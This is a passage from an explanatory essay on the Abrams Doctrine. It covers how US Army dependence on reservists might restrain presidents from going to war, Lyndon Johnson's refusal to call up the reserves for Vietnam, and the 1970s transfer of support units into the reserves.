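# Force structures that make war require public mobilization, from the Abrams Doctrine to AI-heavy forces

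## How dependence on reservists is supposed to restrain a government

The Abrams Doctrine is the claim that General Creighton Abrams, Chief of Staff of the United States Army from 1972 to 1974, put units the Army needs for any large war into its part-time reserves so that no president could fight one without calling up reservists. The Army did move such units, but a writer in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, sees no real evidence that the Army's leaders intended to constrain presidents.

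The way any state builds its forces can determine how many people's lives it must disrupt before it can fight, whatever its constitutional rules for declaring war. The same issue now arises with forces that rely heavily on drones and AI, because a government with such a force might be able to fight while disrupting very few lives.

### Regulars, reservists and the units behind the fighting

Every American military service except the small Space Force has an active component and at least one reserve component. Active members serve full-time, and a president can deploy them without calling up reservists. Most reservists serve part-time and live civilian lives. Those who train regularly normally do so one weekend a month and two weeks a year, about 38 days in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Personnel Issues* (2026).

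The Army has two reserve components, the Army Reserve and the Army National Guard. The Army Reserve is purely federal. A governor commands each state's Guard in floods, fires and riots, but the president commands it once he orders it into federal service. The governor can also keep command while the federal government pays. Guard soldiers usually train under this arrangement, and some patrolled Memphis under it in 2025. Guard soldiers can therefore be on American streets without anyone having called up the reserves for a war. When a president sends Guard units abroad, the governor can no longer use them at home.

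Each year, in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress sets an end strength for each component, which is the number of people it may have on the last day of the budget year. For fiscal 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) gives 328,000 for the Army National Guard and 172,000 for the Army Reserve, and its companion *FY2027 NDAA* note (2026) on the active forces gives 454,000 for the active Army. The Army's part-timers therefore outnumber its regulars by 46,000. The administration's 2027 request for 15,000 more regulars and 3,300 more Guard soldiers would narrow the gap but not close it.

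The kinds of unit in each component matter more here than headcounts. Combat units do the fighting. Support units, which account for more of the soldiers, supply, move, repair, treat, police and build for them. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021), an active infantry brigade has 4,560 soldiers of its own and needs another 7,490 in support units to function. The Budget Office defines support broadly, including artillery and missile defence. Since the 1970s the Army has kept most of its combat soldiers in the active component and most of its support soldiers in the reserves. The Budget Office puts the reserve share of support personnel at 71 percent in one part of the study and 75 percent in another.

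Cost is much of the reason the Army keeps truck companies and engineers part-time. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that an active infantry brigade, with its share of support and overhead, costs $2.92 billion a year, compared with $780 million for a National Guard one. Keeping support units part-time lets the Army afford more full-time fighting brigades.

### What a call-up does

A call-up is an order that brings reservists into full-time service, with or without their consent. They leave home and work for up to a year under one statute and up to two under another. Military pay replaces civilian pay, which for some people means a cut. Reservists can receive between $50 and $3,000 a month from the government to cover part of the loss, but only after long or repeated service, such as eighteen months without a break, so a self-employed plumber on a first twelve-month tour gets nothing.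 For federal employees, the government makes up the difference in basic pay from the start.

When a reservist is called up, the employer loses a trained worker for the length of the call-up. Because some employers cannot spare one, people in key civilian jobs can move to the Standby Reserve, whose members the government can call up involuntarily only in a full mobilization.

Reserve units are based in some 2,700 communities, according to *The Abrams Doctrine* (Jones 2004), a paper written by an Army lieutenant colonel at the Army War College. When a unit deploys, a local hospital may lose several nurses in the same week, or a police department several officers. The state may also lose the engineers and medics it was counting on for the next flood. Jones reported that overseas deployments were already causing tension with state leaders for this reason.

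### A chain of four links

Proponents of the doctrine, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Total Force Policy and the Abrams Doctrine* describes their view, regard dependence on reservists as an "extra-Constitutional tripwire" on a president's use of force. A large call-up would touch communities all over the country and so engage the public. Put that briefly, the argument hides how much it assumes. Spelled out, it runs:

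1. Dependence: without reservists, the force lacks something essential to the war.
2. Order: to get it, the government must issue a visible legal order.
3. Cost: the order imposes costs that many citizens notice.
4. Anticipation: leaders foresee the reaction, and either avoid the war or seek consent first.

The restraint fails if any link fails, so it is less reliable than any single link. As a hypothetical example, if each of four links held four times in five, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in five.

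How much the military depends on reservists varies with the operation and the type of unit it needs. Jones writes flatly that active forces cannot deploy to combat without key reserve units. The Budget Office is more careful but not quite consistent. It says in one place that there is enough active support for "relatively small operations", and in another that the Army needs reservists to deploy even modest numbers of combat units. The Army has plenty of active helicopter brigades but very few active units for civil affairs, the soldiers who deal with a local population, so even a small operation that needs civil affairs units requires a call-up. The Marine Corps still treats its reserves largely as extra strength for when the active force proves too small, so a president who can do the job with active-duty marines alone does not have to call up reservists.

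Dependence on reservists also need not be permanent. The Budget Office calculated that full-time support for 30 active brigades would require at least 148,000 more active soldiers and about $20 billion a year. If the Army stayed the same size, it could support only about 21 active brigades this way. Both options involve large sacrifices, but a rich country could choose either.

The call-up order is perhaps the most reliable part of this restraint, because it rests on statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Duty Statuses* (2026) describes the legal limits on call-ups, especially the need for congressional approval of a full mobilization, as a check on the president's ability to draw on military personnel. But some of the same statutes let reservists serve voluntarily, so if enough of them volunteer, the government can get the port crews and truck drivers it needs without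 compelling anyone.

How much a call-up restrains a government depends on how many people it takes and how unusual it is. The authorized strength of the reserves, excluding the Coast Guard's, is 764,900 people, or roughly one American in 450, and most call-ups take a small part of them. Reservists served an average of about 3,000 person-years on active duty annually in the five years before 1991, and about 146,000 annually from 2002 to 2010. The increase meant far more disruption in total, but each departure may have drawn less notice as people got used to call-ups.

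Anticipation is the hardest link to check. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found little evidence of restraint, but that does not settle much by itself, because a war that a president quietly decided against leaves little trace. Cases in which presidents expected a call-up and went ahead anyway are better evidence. Anticipation also restrains only leaders who expect the call-up to cause trouble, not those who expect the public to welcome it.

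### A port unit and an armoured division

In a hypothetical case, a president decides to send an armoured division of 15,000 regulars to a distant coast. The tanks have to go by ship. The only military unit that takes tanks off trains, lines them up on the quay and stows them in the right order is a reserve port battalion of 400 people, most of them from one harbour town.

Suppose a division cannot sail without reservists who work as crane drivers at a civilian harbour. To send the division, the president has to sign an order calling them up. The harbour then loses its crane drivers, the town's representative in Congress hears about it the same day, and reporters ask what the ships are for. Dependence on reservists works as a restraint if the president expects this reaction and goes to Congress before signing the order.

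The case has some basis in how the Army is organized. Jones lists the terminal battalions, loading units and port security companies that the Army moved into its reserves, and he estimates that at least 95 percent of the Army travels by sea to a large operation. The Budget Office says the Army generally runs port operations for the other services too.

In the invented army, 15,000 soldiers depend entirely on 400 reservists, but calling up the reservists disrupts only 400 families, so the public might barely notice. Anyone designing a force to restrain its government would have to consider how many people a call-up disrupts as well as how badly the force needs them. The president might hire civilian dockers instead, in which case the force would not depend on the reservists.

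### Stopping a war, shortening it, or making it public

Even a chain that holds could do any of three things to a war, and arguments about the Abrams Doctrine often run them together.

Dependence on reservists could make a war impossible to start. In the port case, the war cannot start until the president signs the call-up order, but this dependence gives nobody a veto. If the law lets a president order the call-up alone, needing the missing battalion only adds a step before the war. It becomes a barrier only where someone else must agree to the call-up or the president fears the consequences of ordering it.

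Dependence on reservists could make a war hard to prolong. The main statutes that a president can use without Congress limit involuntary service to 365 days or 24 consecutive months, so a long war uses up units and the government must keep finding new ones. Political pressure could also build. Jones argues that reservists' home communities will press their members of Congress to end a war that is going badly. He considers this the doctrine's true legacy, more useful for getting the Army out of a war than for keeping it from going in. His argument is plausible, but he infers it from where reservists live and names no war that ended sooner because of them. The effect also depends on which units are reservists. Once an armoured division is ashore, the families of the port battalion that unloaded it have much less influence over the war than the families of the truck drivers who must supply it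 every month.

Dependence on reservists could instead just make the start of a war more public. One of the call-up statutes requires the president to report the order to Congress in writing within 24 hours, and people see their neighbours leave, but they may not oppose the war as a result. Jones distinguishes the belief that calling up reservists wins public support for a war from the belief that a president must win public support before calling them up. Only the second describes a restraint. If the first were true, dependence on reservists would make wars easier to sustain, which is close to the opposite of what people praise the Abrams Doctrine for. Jones rejects both beliefs, and studies of public opinion offer some ways to test them.

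### Reserve dependence is not conscription

Unlike conscription, an American reserve call-up compels only people who enlisted, drew pay for weekend training, and knew they might be ordered to serve. A draft therefore reaches households with no connection to the armed forces, which a call-up leaves alone, and people find it easier to dismiss a neighbour's departure if the neighbour volunteered. But a draft mostly takes the young, while a call-up can take a foreman or a nurse in mid-career, whose coworkers soon feel the absence. It is not obvious which disturbs a given town more, though across a whole country the draft surely reaches further.

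Richard Nixon promised in his 1968 campaign to end the draft. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he reasoned that this would deprive antiwar protesters and opponents in Congress of an easy target. Volunteers cost more than conscripts, budgets were shrinking, and reservists cost only a fraction of what regulars do until they are mobilized, so the Pentagon came to rely on its reserves just as it gave up the draft.

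In countries such as Israel, South Korea and Finland, former conscripts fill much of the reserves, so a call-up reaches people who had no choice about joining. American experience is therefore a poor guide to these countries, and vice versa.

A draft and a reserve call-up can also substitute for each other. A government with a working draft can enlarge its active force with conscripts and leave its reservists at home, even if they have essential skills. According to War on the Rocks, President Lyndon Johnson expanded U.S. forces for Vietnam this way, choosing the draft over a large reserve call-up.

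## Why Lyndon Johnson did not call up the reserves for Vietnam

In July 1965 Johnson nearly called up the reserves. The South Vietnamese army was losing badly, and General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, had asked Washington to more than double his troops. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, flew to Saigon to assess the request. On 17 July his deputy cabled him that Johnson would try to push through a reserve call-up, according to the chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Eleven days later Johnson told the country that he would not call up the reserves for now.

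### The proposal and the refusal

McNamara returned on 20 July and proposed raising American strength in Vietnam from 75,000 to 175,000 at once, with perhaps another 100,000 early in 1966. Currie, in *The Army Reserve and Vietnam*, writes that he wanted 125,000 men from the Army's reserve components. Stuckey and Pistorius (1984), in *Mobilization of the Army National Guard and Army Reserve*, put the request at 235,000 members of the Guard and Reserves, along with 375,000 more regulars. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, a record of the White House discussion, also shows McNamara asking for 235,000 and adding that regulars would replace the reservists after a year. The smaller number is probably the Army's share of the larger one, though neither account explains the difference.

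Johnson could raise draft calls without declaring a national emergency or going to Congress, but he had to do one or the other to get these reservists. Declaring an emergency would let him call up as many as a million for a year. Otherwise, he could ask Congress for a special resolution, as John F. Kennedy had done during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

Johnson's advisers argued for a week. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, favoured calling up the reserves, while George Ball and Clark Clifford wanted to leave Vietnam altogether. On 27 July Johnson set out five choices for the National Security Council: bomb North Vietnam into submission, leave, stay at the present strength and keep losing ground, go on a war footing and call up the reserves, or give the commanders the men they asked for without a war footing or a call-up. He favoured the last, and when he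 asked each man whether he agreed, each nodded.

The next day Johnson announced that he was raising the force in Vietnam to 125,000 troops and would send more later. He would also raise the monthly draft call from 17,000 to 35,000, but had concluded that it was "not essential to order Reserve units into service now". *The War Bells Have Rung* (Herring, 2015), a study of Johnson's recorded telephone calls, says he chose noon for the press conference to attract less attention.

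Johnson's announcement understated the deployment he had decided on. Although he refused to call up the reserves, 184,314 American troops were in Vietnam by the end of the year, slightly more than the 175,000 in McNamara's plan, which included a call-up.

### Johnson's reasons

In his memoirs Johnson explained that he did not want to threaten China and the Soviet Union by calling up large numbers of reservists. He thought that if the United States went on a war footing, North Vietnam would ask both countries for more help and they would feel forced to give it. He made much the same argument in private on 26 July, when he told Senator Richard Russell, his old mentor, that a call-up would be "too dramatic" and would commit him "where I can't get out". Russell replied that the 1961 call-up had caught the Kremlin's attention and that another might send North Vietnam a useful message, but he did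 not persuade Johnson.

Historians doubt that this was the whole explanation. Johnson gave his biographer Doris Kearns two further reasons, which Stuckey and Pistorius quote. Congress was still working on Medicare and the voting rights bill that summer, and he feared that opponents would use an openly declared war to block the Great Society, his programme of domestic reform. He also feared that the political right, once it knew how badly the war was going, would demand an invasion of North Vietnam.

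Johnson also wanted to avoid a debate in Congress. In June Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, warned him that with another resolution on Vietnam "the roof will blow off". McNamara told Johnson on 2 July that he could send troops without new legislation, but would almost surely want to ask Congress for more authority if he called up the reserves. Thirty-three House Democrats reported "heavy flak" from families that a call-up would affect.

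Currie concludes that the decision was "almost purely political". Herring also thinks domestic politics came first, but he warns that the motive remains a matter of speculation, partly because Johnson often told people what he thought they wanted to hear. One weakness of the explanation about China and the Soviet Union is that both could see the draft calls double and the troops arrive, though a call-up would still have been a stronger signal. All these reasons probably weighed against a call-up, and Johnson never had to rank them.

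A call-up also had real military drawbacks. Westmoreland later wrote that he had opposed one in 1965 because, without new legislation, reservists would serve only a year, and he expected a longer war. He also remembered the pressure to bring the Berlin reservists home before their year was up. *Repercussions from the Vietnam Mobilization Decision* (Bruen, 1972) reports that General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, conceded that reserve units would need four months to get ready, about as long as draftees. But the Joint Chiefs' historians found no evidence that the July meeting discussed the military merits of a call-up.

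Later events also suggest that legal limits were not the reason Johnson did not call up the reserves. In October 1966 Congress let him call up reserve units for up to 24 months without declaring an emergency. This removed much of Westmoreland's objection and let Johnson avoid a new vote, but he still called up no reserves for another fifteen months.

### What the Army used instead

The Army grew from 965,000 soldiers in 1964 to 1,527,000 in 1968, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Origins of the Total Force* (2011). Most of the new soldiers were draftees or men who volunteered because they expected to be drafted. The Army put many of them in new units built around experienced officers and sergeants from existing ones. It also sent specialists from Europe and the United States to Vietnam, leaving gaps in both places. Eventually, 40 percent of officers and 70 percent of enlisted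 soldiers had less than two years' service.

Bruen, an Army lieutenant colonel who had commanded a battalion in Vietnam, describes how this affected career soldiers. They moved constantly between assignments and went back to Vietnam two, three or four times. Wives of transportation officers told him they would make their husbands resign rather than accept a third or fourth tour. Lieutenants became captains after two years, while many of their superiors had waited more than six. Bruen links the resulting inexperience to poor discipline and argues that older reservists would have kept the Army's drug problem from growing as it did.

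Some of this damage came from other choices. The Army sent individuals to Vietnam for one-year tours and gave most of its qualified officers only six months in command there, which would have disrupted units whoever served in them. Bruen answers that Congress would have pressed the Army to keep reserve units together and so to change these policies. But when reserve units finally reached Vietnam in 1968, the Army moved many of their members out and replaced them with strangers.

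Sending regulars to Vietnam also left fewer of them for a crisis elsewhere, so the Pentagon created the Selected Reserve Force in late 1965 to fill the gap. It had 150,000 members, 120,000 of them from the Army National Guard, according to the National Guard's *1965* (2016). They trained 50 percent more than other reservists and had priority for equipment, some of which the Army took from other reserve units. By July 1966, 88 percent of the force's Guard units had passed a test of whether they could mobilize within seven days, but Johnson kept refusing to call up the reserves.

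### A limit on the size of the war

The Joint Chiefs kept asking for reservists. In October 1966 they asked Johnson to call up 688,500 from all the services by December. He refused again and set a ceiling of 470,000 troops in Vietnam by June 1968, although the commanders had asked for 542,000 by the end of 1967.

By the spring of 1967, officials in Washington recognized calling up the reserves as a boundary. William Bundy of the State Department compared it to the Plimsoll line, the mark on a ship's hull that shows its maximum safe load. He wrote that crossing it would mean a major debate in Congress, which might encourage Hanoi and also create pressure to mine North Vietnam's main harbour. Pentagon analysts calculated that without reservists or more troops from Europe, the services could supply only 66,000 of the 186,000 additional troops that Westmoreland's command had requested. In August,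 Johnson approved between 45,000 and 50,000.

Johnson expected a reserve call-up to hurt him politically, which is how dependence on mobilization is supposed to restrain a leader. This expectation helped to hold down each increase in the force, and may have kept the war smaller than the generals wanted. But the restraint failed because Johnson did not depend on the reserves enough. He could meet much of the demand for troops by drafting more men, so he never had to choose between calling up reservists and giving up the war. By the end of 1967, the ceiling for Vietnam had reached 525,000 troops.

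It is harder to say what Johnson would have done without a draft. Currie suggests that a request to Congress in 1965 might have shortened the war by exposing how shallow the public's commitment was. Harry Summers, an Army colonel, later made the failure to rally the public central to his account of the defeat. But Congress could easily have backed the war if it had debated the question. Only two senators and no House members had voted against the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorized Johnson to use force in 1964. Bruen interprets the congressional record for 1965 to 1967 as showing that Congress, apart from some senior members, was receptive to a call-up. The *New York Times* reported that most members were relieved when Johnson did not order one. Both accounts may be right, since members could have been willing to approve a call-up but preferred not to be asked.

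### The call-up of May 1968

On 23 January 1968 North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship. Two days later Johnson called up 14,801 reservists from the Navy and the air forces, but none from the Army. On 31 January North Vietnam and its allies in the South began the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks whose strength surprised the American command and the public. The Joint Chiefs asked again for Army reservists. McNamara opposed the request, although he had proposed calling up the reserves in 1965.

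Johnson approved a call-up on 13 March, two weeks after McNamara left office. Planners first worked on calling up reservists in two stages, of about 45,000 and 41,000 people. By 2 April the Army's list had shrunk to 54,000, and two days later Clifford, the new defense secretary, rejected that as too expensive. On 13 May the Army brought 76 units with 20,034 members onto active duty, plus 2,752 individual reservists. The total was less than a fifth of the 125,000 McNamara had wanted from the Army's reserves three years earlier.

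Johnson had approved a call-up while he was still publicly a candidate, and it became smaller after he announced on 31 March that he would not run for re-election. These dates do not fit very well with Currie's claim that the announcement removed the last real political obstacle to a call-up. The Army's own review attributed the final size mainly to money.

The Army handled the call-up badly. Most of the Army Reserve members learned of it from the news before they received official notice. More than a third of the officers had not finished the basic course for their branch. Of the 76 units, 59 were or had been in the Selected Reserve Force, which was supposed to be ready, yet Stuckey and Pistorius report that the Army gave all 76 its lowest equipment rating, C-4. The Army had fixed the equipment shortages by mid-July, but some units needed six or seven months of training before they could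 leave for Vietnam.

Reactions to the call-up varied at home. When a fuel-truck company left Yakima, Washington, the chamber of commerce gave it a party and a high-school band played. In Massachusetts, members of a maintenance battalion complained to their senators that they were not ready for Vietnam. Edward Kennedy asked the Army to delay sending them, but the Army refused. The battalion members also joined reservists from five other units in a lawsuit with 256 plaintiffs, who argued that the president could not call them up without declaring an emergency. The Supreme Court turned them down by eight votes to one, and the battalion went to Vietnam.

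Forty-three of the 76 units served in Vietnam, and the other 33 stayed in the United States to rebuild the force available for other crises. Army Reserve units performed well and won many decorations, but Army reservists made up less than 5 percent of the Army's force in the war. Currie doubts they made any real difference.

### The reserves as a refuge from the draft

Johnson drafted civilians but left reservists at home, which gave young men a good reason to join the reserves. A Pentagon study in 1966 found that 71 percent of reservists had joined because of the draft, and units had long waiting lists. Reservists were whiter, richer and better connected than soldiers in the active forces. A call-up therefore became harder with each year that Johnson put it off, because more reservists had joined to avoid the war and had families who could complain effectively.

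Career Guard and Reserve members resented their new reputation as a shelter for draft dodgers. They were also losing equipment to the regular Army, so on the whole their units were less ready in early 1968 than before the war. Currie, Stuckey and Pistorius all had ties to the reserves, which may have inclined them to think Johnson should have called up the reserves, but people who weren't reservists also criticized his decision. Melvin Laird, who became defense secretary in 1969, called the choice of the draft over the reserves a mistake. By then he had ordered the services to prepare the Guard and Reserve to be their first source of reinforcements in any future emergency.

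## How the Army moved its support units into the reserves

The Army had already begun the change that Laird's order extended to all the services. Crane and Gentile (2015), in *Understanding the Abrams Doctrine*, date the first transfers of support units to 1969, when Westmoreland, back from Vietnam, was the Army's chief of staff. Because Johnson had relied on the draft, the Army had many of the same kinds of unit in both its active and reserve components. It had to shrink as the war wound down, and the cheapest way to remove the duplication was to cut the full-time units. The savings could help pay for new weapons the war had delayed.

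### From a memorandum to a policy

On 22 December 1969 Westmoreland wrote that the Army must treat its reserves as the first source of certain extra units and individuals in any rapid expansion. Laird's memorandum of 21 August 1970 used nearly the same words for all the services, making the Guard and Reserve the "initial and primary source for augmentation of the active forces" in any emergency that required a rapid and substantial expansion. In *The Evolution of U.S. Military Policy from the Constitution to the Present*, a RAND Corporation history for the Army, Markel, Evans and colleagues (2020) write that Laird had probably told his subordinates what he wanted some months before he put it in writing.

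Laird called his idea the total force concept. He told the services to apply it whenever they planned, staffed, equipped or used their reserves, according to the National Commission on the Future of the Army's paper *The Total Force Policy and Integration of Active and Reserve Units* (2015). In 1973 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger turned the concept into the Total Force Policy, keeping Laird's wording almost unchanged.

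Neither man specified which jobs reservists should do. The Army could have obeyed Laird by keeping enough truck companies and engineers in the active force and holding the reserves back until it ran out of regulars. Markel and colleagues note that the country had used its reserves in roughly this way between the Second World War and Vietnam. A president with such an army could have fought a fairly large war without reservists. Instead, the Army planned to use reserve units from the first weeks of a war. Its dependence on a call-up therefore came from how it carried out the policy, not from the policy itself.

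### Budgets, volunteers and Soviet divisions

Nixon's decision to end the draft made soldiers scarcer and more expensive. The Gates Commission, which he appointed to plan the change, calculated that the pay it recommended would sustain armed forces of 2.5 million people, compared with 3.4 million at the height of the Vietnam War. Monthly pay for a soldier in the fourth enlisted grade with less than two years' service was already rising, from $122.30 in 1964 to $249.90 by 1971. Inflation and opposition to the war also made Congress unwilling to spend more on defence. Markel and colleagues show that the active Army shrank from about 1.3 million soldiers in mid-1970 to just over 800,000 two years later.

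Meanwhile the Soviet Union had built a nuclear arsenal roughly equal to the American one, so the NATO allies could no longer rely on nuclear superiority to make up for their smaller armies. Schlesinger told Congress that 58 Soviet and allied divisions stood ready in central Europe against 29 larger NATO divisions, only four of them American. The Soviet side would have 80 to 90 after mobilizing. *The Sixteen Division Force* (Abrams, 1975), a thesis by General Abrams's son and namesake, then an Army major, gives these figures.

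In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the United States would need 17 divisions, with their support, within 90 days of the start of a war in Europe. The Marines would provide two and the Army 15, at least one more than the active Army was due to have. Earlier presidents had planned for two major wars and a minor one at the same time. Nixon had already lowered the target to one major war and one minor one, but even this was more than the active forces could manage. Laird wanted reservists to make up the difference, though he told Congress that the country would quickly have to make them readier to fight.

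### Why truck companies moved before tank brigades

Reservists had little time to train, which helps explain why the Army relied on them mainly for support. Westmoreland told a House subcommittee in 1971 that, with a few weeks of training a year, he could expect them to become proficient only up to the level of a company, a unit of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers. He thought adding training days would drive away recruits.

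A truck company can do useful work once its members can drive, maintain and load their trucks, but a tank company has to fight as part of a battalion and a brigade, whose commanders and staffs also need practice working together. The Army expected a war in Europe to be short and to start with little warning, leaving no time for this practice after a call-up. It therefore gave priority to company-sized support units that could leave early. General William DePuy, a senior Army planner, told Congress in 1972 that the plans for Europe already went to "the ragged edge" in relying on reservists.

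Many reserve units fell short even of the company standard. In 1970 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined ten units and found none ready to deploy on schedule. In fiscal 1975 just over half of the reserves' major combat units reached company-level readiness, and only one brigade had done so the year before. Units also ran short of people as the draft ended. In fiscal 1973 the Army National Guard missed its target for total strength by 16,733 and the Army Reserve by 25,801. A president who called up these units would have had to wait for many of them to be ready.

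### Abrams's bargain over 785,000 soldiers

When Abrams became chief of staff in 1972, he wanted to stop the Army from shrinking. He believed it needed 16 active divisions to meet its commitments without using nuclear weapons, and he and his closest subordinates judged that 785,000 regulars were the most they could get. Crane and Gentile write that neither number came from any sophisticated staff analysis. The figure of 16 did have a precedent, since the Joint Chiefs had estimated 15 divisions for Europe and there was one more in Korea.

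Abrams took his case to Schlesinger in a meeting that the secretary of the Army attended and later described. Abrams talked about the Soviet threat and what the Army should be able to do about it, without mentioning either number. Schlesinger was so impressed that he promised him the forces, and he approved the figure of 785,000 when Abrams came back with it. Jones describes a more explicit exchange, in which Schlesinger agreed to resist cuts and support more divisions as long as Abrams did not ask for more soldiers. In either version, Abrams got a stable number of regulars and had to find the extra divisions within it.

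Abrams also needed the support of Congress, where many members thought the Army had too many support soldiers for each combat soldier. In March 1974 he told a House subcommittee that the goal was 14 active divisions, then said later in the same testimony that his "personal goal" was 16, with eight more in the reserves. The younger Abrams writes that the new number surprised many officers on the Army staff, who then had to work out how to reach it. Congress left the Army's strength alone that year, for the first time in five years. Members who had wanted to cut the Army could now see it turning support jobs into combat ones. Historians dispute whether Abrams also wanted to limit presidents' ability to go to war, but this bargain with Congress gave him enough reason to rely on reservists.

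### How 16 divisions fit into 785,000 soldiers

Planners often divide the Army's total active strength by its number of active divisions. The result is much larger than a division because the total includes everyone in support units, schools, depots and headquarters.

| Army or proposal | Active soldiers | Active divisions | Soldiers per division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army of 1964 | 969,000 | 16 | about 61,000 |
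| Plans before Abrams's decision | more than 800,000 | a little over 13 | about 60,000 |
| Abrams's plan | 785,000 | 16 | about 49,000 |

At 60,000 soldiers per division, 16 divisions would have required 960,000 regulars. Abrams had 785,000, or about 49,000 per division, the lowest ratio since 1950, before the Korean War.

The Army's planners allowed 16,000 soldiers for a division, 16,000 for its initial support and another 16,000 to sustain it in more than sixty days of combat. If regulars had filled all these places, 16 divisions would have used 768,000 of the Army's 785,000 regulars. The remaining 17,000 would have been too few to run all its schools, depots and headquarters, so reservists had to fill some of the places. This calculation is an illustration, not the Army's own accounting.

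The Army also could not save enough soldiers by making each division smaller. Abrams's plan had 11,000 fewer soldiers per division than the earlier plans, and taking all of them from the division itself would have left it with only 5,000. Most of the reduction had to come from the units that supported it.

The three new divisions needed 48,000 soldiers at the planners' rate, close to the 50,000 active positions that Markel and colleagues say the Army converted from support to combat. The divisions also needed 96,000 soldiers to support them, just as the Army was giving up 50,000 support positions. On these figures, reservists and allies had to fill about 146,000 support positions that regulars would otherwise have filled.

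The real number was probably smaller. The Army abolished some headquarters, and in 1974 it ordered a study of whether its planners' allowance of 48,000 was too generous. The younger Abrams reports that reserve units already made up 26 of the Army's 40 support increments, the blocks of 16,000 in the planners' formula, so regulars had to fill only 14. Those 14 increments and 16 full divisions would take 480,000 regulars, leaving about 305,000 for everything else.

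Zeb Bradford and Frederic Brown, two career soldiers, argued instead for fewer divisions with more equipment and support, partly because armies at war had repeatedly needed more support than they had in peacetime. They favored 11 divisions for an army of 762,000. DePuy had told Abrams that the Army had enough resources for 10 good divisions. But the Army's leaders feared that if they cut manpower to buy equipment, Congress would accept the cut and keep the money. Abrams's plan protected the Army's size but, as his son acknowledges, sacrificed some readiness, because Congress also pushed the Army to finish the reorganization by mid-1976.

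### Reserve units and allied help

From 1974 the Army used a process called Total Force Analysis to decide which units to keep full-time. Planners listed the units a war would require and when each had to arrive. They generally put units needed early in the active component and later ones in the reserves, but they also gave many reserve support units early arrival dates. Most of the support units that moved to the reserves served a whole corps, which commands several divisions, or a larger formation. A division could therefore look complete on its own base even though much of the organization that would supply it in a war was in the reserves. It might also reach Europe and begin fighting before all its support arrived.

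To make this less risky, the Army decided in 1971 to give every early-deploying unit, regular or reserve, at least 80 percent of its authorized equipment. In 1972, the reserves as a whole still had only 49 percent, by value, of the equipment they needed for mobilization, and in 1976 they had 64 percent.

Roundout brigades reduced the number of regulars needed within the divisions themselves. A full division had three brigades, but the Army kept some divisions at two active brigades and assigned each a National Guard brigade as its third. It had previously done this only with battalions and smaller units. Abrams could then count a division as active while regulars filled only part of it, and the Guard brigade gained a stronger claim to modern equipment and training. By the end of 1976, four divisions had roundout brigades.

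The planners intended other divisions to leave first, which would give the Guard brigades time to train after a call-up. This suited a long mobilization against the Soviet Union better than a sudden crisis elsewhere. In 1980 Robert Komer, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators that a rapid deployment would be too fast to wait for the reserve brigade. A roundout brigade is also a weak restraint on a president, because a division can leave without it or take an active brigade from another division. In 1990 the Army sent roundout divisions to the Persian Gulf without their Guard brigades.

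Host-nation support from allies reduced the number of American support soldiers the Army needed in Europe. Western Europe had recovered from the Second World War and could provide transport, military police and other services behind the front. Jones explains that this let Abrams move some American soldiers in Europe from support to combat units without changing the total number there. If war came, the allies would provide the missing support until American reservists arrived.

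The Army depended less on reservists where the host nation provided support. In Germany, American divisions could start fighting with support from local trucks and police. In a country that offered no such help, they would need American support units sooner, which would require an earlier call-up. The reorganization was therefore likely to hinder a president more in a distant war of his own choosing than in the defence of Europe, though a rich ally elsewhere could offer the same services.

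### Where a deployment would stop

Suppose a president in the late 1970s wants to send one of the new divisions to a Middle Eastern country that can offer little help, but refuses to call up reservists. The division has two active brigades and one from the Guard. It can still leave its base without the Guard brigade, though it will be weaker.

The division's tanks and other heavy equipment then have to travel to a port by road or rail and be loaded onto ships. The Army moved the loading and port units that do this work into its reserves. If it has no active units left to send and cannot hire civilians instead, the equipment stays at the port. The soldiers can still fly to the Middle East, but they will arrive without most of their equipment.

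If the president finds enough regulars to load the ships, the division next needs its 16,000 initial support soldiers. The active Army had 14 support increments, enough on paper to give seven divisions both their initial and their sustaining support. A single division could therefore go short only if the reserves held nearly all of some particular kind of unit, such as the truck companies that carry fuel.

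A war that needed eight or more divisions would require more support units than the active Army had, even on paper. In practice the limit was lower, because the Army also had to support its troops in Germany and Korea. Some divisions could fight at first with only their initial support, but would begin to run short after about two months. The reorganization therefore made a reserve call-up very hard to avoid in a large war. In a small one, a president might need only a few specialized units, and in 1976 Congress let him call up as many as 50,000 reservists for 90 days without its approval. The Pentagon had asked for this power largely to get deployment and supply units quickly.

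### How dependent the Army was by 1990

In 1975, 26 of the Army's support increments, or 65 percent, were in the reserves. That was not far below the reserve share of support personnel that the Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021. The two measures are not quite the same, but they suggest that the Army created most of its present dependence on reserve support within about six years of the first transfers.

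During the 1980s the reserves grew while the active Army stayed at about 780,000 soldiers. Ronald Reagan was spending heavily on defence, but Congress wanted to put new Army units in the reserves. In 1982 the House Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to use reservists for new units unless it had persuasive evidence that they required regulars. The authorized strength of the Army's organized reserve units rose from about 544,000 in 1977 to 780,000 in 1991, about the size of the active Army for most of the 1980s.

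John Marsh, the secretary of the Army, told senators in 1983 that the Army had already moved many of its less urgent tasks to the reserves and could not move more. Francis Greenlief, a retired general who ran the National Guard's main lobbying association, was also reluctant to take on more missions without many more people and much more equipment.

The Army had also tried to connect regulars and reservists in practice through Capstone, a programme begun in 1979 that assigned each reserve unit to the headquarters it would serve under in a war, so that the unit could train for its wartime job. Markel and colleagues cite a 1992 General Accounting Office audit, which found that 461 of about 5,500 active and reserve units had not heard from their wartime headquarters in more than two years. This was probably due in part to the end of the Cold War, which had left many headquarters unsure what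 war to plan for.

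## Whether the Army meant to tie presidents' hands

The Army came to depend on its reserves mostly because it needed more divisions than its limited number of regulars could fill. Many people believe Abrams also wanted to stop presidents from fighting another war the way Johnson had fought in Vietnam. Abrams died in September 1974, while still chief of staff, and never set out such a doctrine, so the evidence for this motive is mostly what others said about him afterwards.

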